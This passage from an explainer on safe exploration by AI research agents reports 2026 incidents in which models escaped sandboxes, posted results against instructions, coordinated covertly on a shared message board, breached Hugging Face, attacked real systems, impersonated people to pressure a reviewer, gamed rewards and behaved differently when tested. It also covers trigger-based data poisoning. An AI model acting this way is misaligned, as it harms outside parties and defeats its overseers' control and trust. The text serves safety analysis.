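| A trained model with dangerous abilities or behavior | Only through tests, which can miss it | Not always, because it may need a particular prompt | Yes, by deleting the model, until it acts or someone copies it |

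The methods work best when the harm is lost computing time. The computing time a training run takes is roughly proportional to the number of examples, so an agent can predict it from smaller runs, and people can set a harm budget in hours or dollars. Data loss is less predictable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose commands had stopped responding. The model tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, and the work survived only because the command timed out.

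Safety margins can rarely be measured for effects on outside systems, because when an agent stays off the internet, there is no measure of how close it came to getting on. Trained models are an intermediate case, because people can score them on a safety test, but only for the behavior that the test covers.

Some research agents have a formal limit only on how much computing they use. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe an agent modeled on Bayesian optimization that chooses among research ideas written as text. Its stated goal is to find the best-performing idea within a total computing budget, with no constraint on safety. The agent ranks ideas by promise instead of predicting a number for each, so it has no confidence interval that could certify an idea as safe. It audits results and discards those obtained by cheating, but only after the experiment has run. Jiang,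 Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, list safe exploration during reinforcement learning as an open challenge.

### Experiments that reached outside systems in 2026

In one case, an OpenAI model was working on a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only in an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post results publicly. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, an isolated computer meant to restrict what it could reach, and then posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but nobody could undo the harm, though it was small, because other participants had already seen the result and six later record entries cite it.

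OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar failures. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the missed ones as low severity.

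The most serious case came from tests of how well models can attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. They also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and restarted the tests before understanding what the messages meant.

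By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and obtained limited private data. They also gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests. The agents had been looking for ways to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

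In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. The company also moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

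Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left access open. In the most serious incident, a model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed the incidents, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other.

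Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect and alerts a person. It also asks its partners to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and tell the model exactly what it may access.

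The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access to measure what they could do at their most capable. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm. It now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

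These cases do not give a general accident rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while ten in 122 is about one in 12. The tests differed in their models, tasks and access to the internet, so a rate measured under one set of conditions may greatly underestimate the risk under another.

The Hugging Face case also undermines the assumption that one experiment does not affect the next. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes an investigator from METR, an independent evaluation group, who found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 had worked together on the attack. If an agent can leave help for later agents, later runs are riskier than earlier ones. A laboratory that estimates the risk of each run in isolation and divides its total risk allowance accordingly will then allow too many runs.

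Such harm can also take a long time to find. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. That is far too long for a laboratory to rely on such discoveries to teach its agent which settings are safe.

### Whether small changes in training have small effects

The Lipschitz and Gaussian process methods assume that similar settings have similar safety margins. In fine-tuning, it is hard even to say which margins to measure, because training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behavior broadly (*emergent misalignment*). For example, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt they tried, not just those about money.

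Anthropic found a similar pattern in a much larger model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training the model on 80 environments vulnerable to *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

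Neither result shows that behavior changes suddenly. The misalignment might grow gradually with the number of bad examples, and a Lipschitz bound could then still hold. But an agent training a model to write code might measure only whether the code is safe, and so certify a setting that makes the model dangerous in conversations about biology.

Clarke and colleagues also found that harmless data can become harmful when an agent adds more harmless data. They told a small language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, in reply to a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the trained copy gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and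 to none of the others.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when none came from the German-speaking model, 58.7% when 30% did, and 0% when all did. An agent that tested each kind of data separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. If every example with a hidden trait contains both the same task and the same trigger (here, the name Michael), training cannot tell which of the two goes with the trait and mostly links it to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out that link, so training connects the trait to the trigger instead. The share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation is

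1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q · n))

where p is the number of examples with the trait, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how much evidence training needs before it links the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 examples with the trait produce about 3% of it on their own. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, the share rises to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, it stays at 3%.

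The effect also occurs with misbehavior. The researchers trained a model only on examples of cheating on graded tasks, paired with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. The model then gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions that came with this instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7%. With a normal instruction it was 4.5%, so a safety test using only that instruction would have missed the change.

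This challenges the way people describe a setting more than it challenges smoothness. A rise from 0% to 58.7% as the share of risky data grows by 30 percentage points averages about 2 points per percentage point, which a Lipschitz constant could allow. But the share of risky data is not enough to describe the experiment. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share could produce a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one. An agent would also have to know the trigger to measure the margin correctly. The evidence comes mostly from two small models and purpose-built data, and the height and position of the peak varied when the researchers repeated the experiment.

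Other changes do look sudden. Researchers have reported abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger, though critics reply that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the abilities. Suppose an attack requires 50 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. A score based on completed attacks would stay near zero and then rise sharply, while a score based on single steps would rise steadily.

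The choice of score can give earlier warning, but it cannot remove the danger, because only a completed attack does the damage. In the public benchmark case, earlier OpenAI models had also run into the sandbox's restrictions and given up, so a count of escapes would have been zero until the first model succeeded. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the computer environment had become more common during a training run. Tracking those attempts could have shown the safety margin shrinking before any agent got out.

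A safety score from one point in training may not apply at another, because a model's behavior can change as training continues. In an effect known as grokking, a small network can memorize its training examples and only much later begin to answer new questions correctly. Behavior can also disappear. When Clarke and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the German answers usually appeared and then vanished later in training.

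### A certificate that fails without warning

An invented version of the fine-tuning example shows what a sudden change does to a certificate. Suppose the company adopts a harder safety test, on which a model must score at least 70 out of 100. With risky examples making up 10% of the training data, the model scores 96, so its margin is 26 points. The score can be wrong by up to 2 points, and the engineers assume that it changes by at most 1 point for each percentage point of risky data. The agent can then certify every share x for which

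26 − 2 − 1 · (x − 10) ≥ 0

which means shares up to 34%.

In reality, the score falls by 0.8 points for each percentage point added to the share until the share reaches 25%, when the score drops by another 40 points. The table shows what the agent would find if it increased the share cautiously and every measurement happened to be exact.

| Share of risky examples | Score | Margin | Certified up to |
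|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 26 | 34% |
| 20% | 88 | 18 | 36% |
| 24% | 84.8 | 14.8 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 44 | −26 | – |

In the reactor, testing intermediate settings showed that the Lipschitz constant was wrong, because the temperature was already rising faster than the constant allowed. The same tests don't reveal the error here, because every result before 25% is consistent with the assumed slope. Each of those results also extends the certified set further past the point where the model becomes unsafe.

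A larger constant would not be practical either. To allow for the drop between 24% and 25%, the engineers would need a constant of at least 40.8. With a constant of 41, the agent could use the first measurement to certify shares only up to about 10.6%. In a training set of 10,000 examples, it could replace about 59 ordinary examples with risky ones before it had to train and test another model. If the drop happens at a single point, no constant is large enough.

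The company can instead set up the experiment so that the failure at 25% wastes only one training run. If the company withholds tools and internet access until the model passes the test, and deletes the model if it fails, an unsafe score does no harm outside the experiment. The agent can then explore under a limit on the share of runs that fail, and it does not need a Lipschitz constant. This works only if a failed model cannot affect anything else before the company deletes it.

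### Ways to make harm reversible

*Isolated copies* let an agent try an experiment without changing the original. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, call this *branching*. The agent copies its working environment, changes the copy, and then keeps or discards it. The copy has to include everything the experiment depends on. If an agent runs a program connected to a database and copies only the program, its changes will still reach the original database. Copying only the database may leave the program using old information about it.

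Existing tools cannot yet handle the number of copies that an agent may need. Ang and colleagues tested five databases on tasks that required repeated branching, and none completed the benchmark. In one 1,000-step search, one database completed 3% of the steps and another 17% before the two-hour limit. Speed is improving, though, and their own tool saved a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.5 seconds, compared with 8.8 seconds for an existing one.

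Working on a copy protects only the systems that were copied. An agent can copy a company's database but not a website that someone else runs, so for the website it can at best practice on recorded or simulated responses. Copying also does not keep data secret, so Ang and colleagues propose separate controls on where data may go. In the Hugging Face case, the sandboxes were separate but shared a service for installing software, and the agents used that service to communicate and to reach the internet.

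*Snapshots* are saved versions that people can return to. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company returned to a snapshot from before the model learned this behavior, losing three days of training, and corrected the training environments before continuing.

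A snapshot helps only if people notice the problem and have a version that predates it. If a behavior stays hidden for a month and the laboratory keeps each snapshot for a week, every saved version may contain it. Restoring a system also does not remove the cause of the problem. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in July, the message board disappeared, but the same models soon built another.

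*Capped resources* limit how much an agent can spend or how long it can run. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had a fixed allowance for model use, and both main runs ended with more than half of it unspent. The cap made the maximum financial loss clear from the start, but it did not limit what the agents could do with their full access to the web, where a single message can leak a secret at almost no cost.

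A cap on each run might still have reduced the risk in the Hugging Face case, because the agents that drove the incident used unusually large amounts of reasoning. But those agents pooled their work across separate runs. If 700 agents each have an allowance of $100 and can cooperate, they have $70,000 between them. The laboratory therefore needs a cap on the total as well as on each run, and a barrier that stops runs from helping each other.

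Researchers can train small models first, just as chemists test a reaction in a flask before scaling it up. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. If a small model learns to cheat in a training environment, people can fix the environment before a more capable model trains in it.

A good result from a small model can mislead. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on outdated bird names made GPT-4.1, a large model, answer like someone from the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in smaller models with publicly available weights, so an agent that had tried the data only on those models could have concluded that it was harmless. Their own experiments also suggest that some models need more bad data than others to pick up a habit. Qwen3-8B picked up the German habit from about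 500 examples when the rest of the data was clean, while the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand, in a smaller training set.

These measures work best together. The fine-tuning agent could train a small model in a sealed copy, save a snapshot before each stage, and move to the full model only after people had reviewed the results. It should test the full model without tools before giving it any. A leak would still be irreversible, so the company also needs a separate limit on outside access that the agent cannot change.

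### When the safety score itself is wrong

All of these decisions depend on measurements of how a model behaves, and the model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is taking a test. Suppose it recognizes a test with probability q and then behaves perfectly, but otherwise misbehaves at a rate r. The test will show a rate of

(1 − q) · r

If a model misbehaves 2% of the time in ordinary use but behaves well in the 20% of tests it recognizes, the measured rate of misbehavior is 1.6%. Further training might make it recognize 90% of tests and misbehave 10% of the time in ordinary use. The measured rate would then be 1%, so the model would seem safer even though it misbehaved five times as often in ordinary use.

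More tests of the same kind would not correct this error, just as more readings would not correct a thermometer that always reads too low. This error is also harder to adjust for than a constant one, because it can change from one setting to the next. The agent might even favor the settings where the test works worst, since those have the highest scores.

The incidents of 2026 show that agents can also make the opposite error. The Claude models did harm partly because they mistook real systems for a simulation. One of them, Mythos 5, noted early on that publishing its software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognizing that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic points out that these were single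 incidents, not a controlled comparison. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a test.

A model's belief that it is being tested could therefore make it behave better or worse, depending on what it thinks the test rewards. In the Hugging Face case, the agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would grade them and became more reckless as a result. People cannot correct the score by a fixed amount, because they don't know how large the error is or whether it makes the score too high or too low.

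The conditions a model is tested under can affect the result as much as the model's beliefs about the test. In an OpenAI test of how often a model would try to compromise the systems around it, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company added the instructions and software used in its public products. A score measured with those protections would badly understate the risk of running the same model without them, as OpenAI did in July. The agent should treat these conditions as part of the setting and measure the margin again whenever they change.

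Several checks can reveal an unreliable score. People can change details of a test that should not affect the answer, such as whether the target looks fictional, and see whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic is investigating its incidents this way and by examining the models' internal activity. People can also replay situations from real use, as OpenAI did with its earlier failures, or monitor a limited release and pause it if necessary. A model's written reasoning may show that it suspects a test, unless training has taught it to hide such thoughts. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on this reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and has since added technical measures to reduce the risk.

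In the fine-tuning example, the company should keep one set of tests that the agent never sees and never uses to choose its next experiment. If a model scores 95 on the agent's own test but only 72 on the hidden one, the agent should stop increasing the share of risky examples until people find out why the scores differ.
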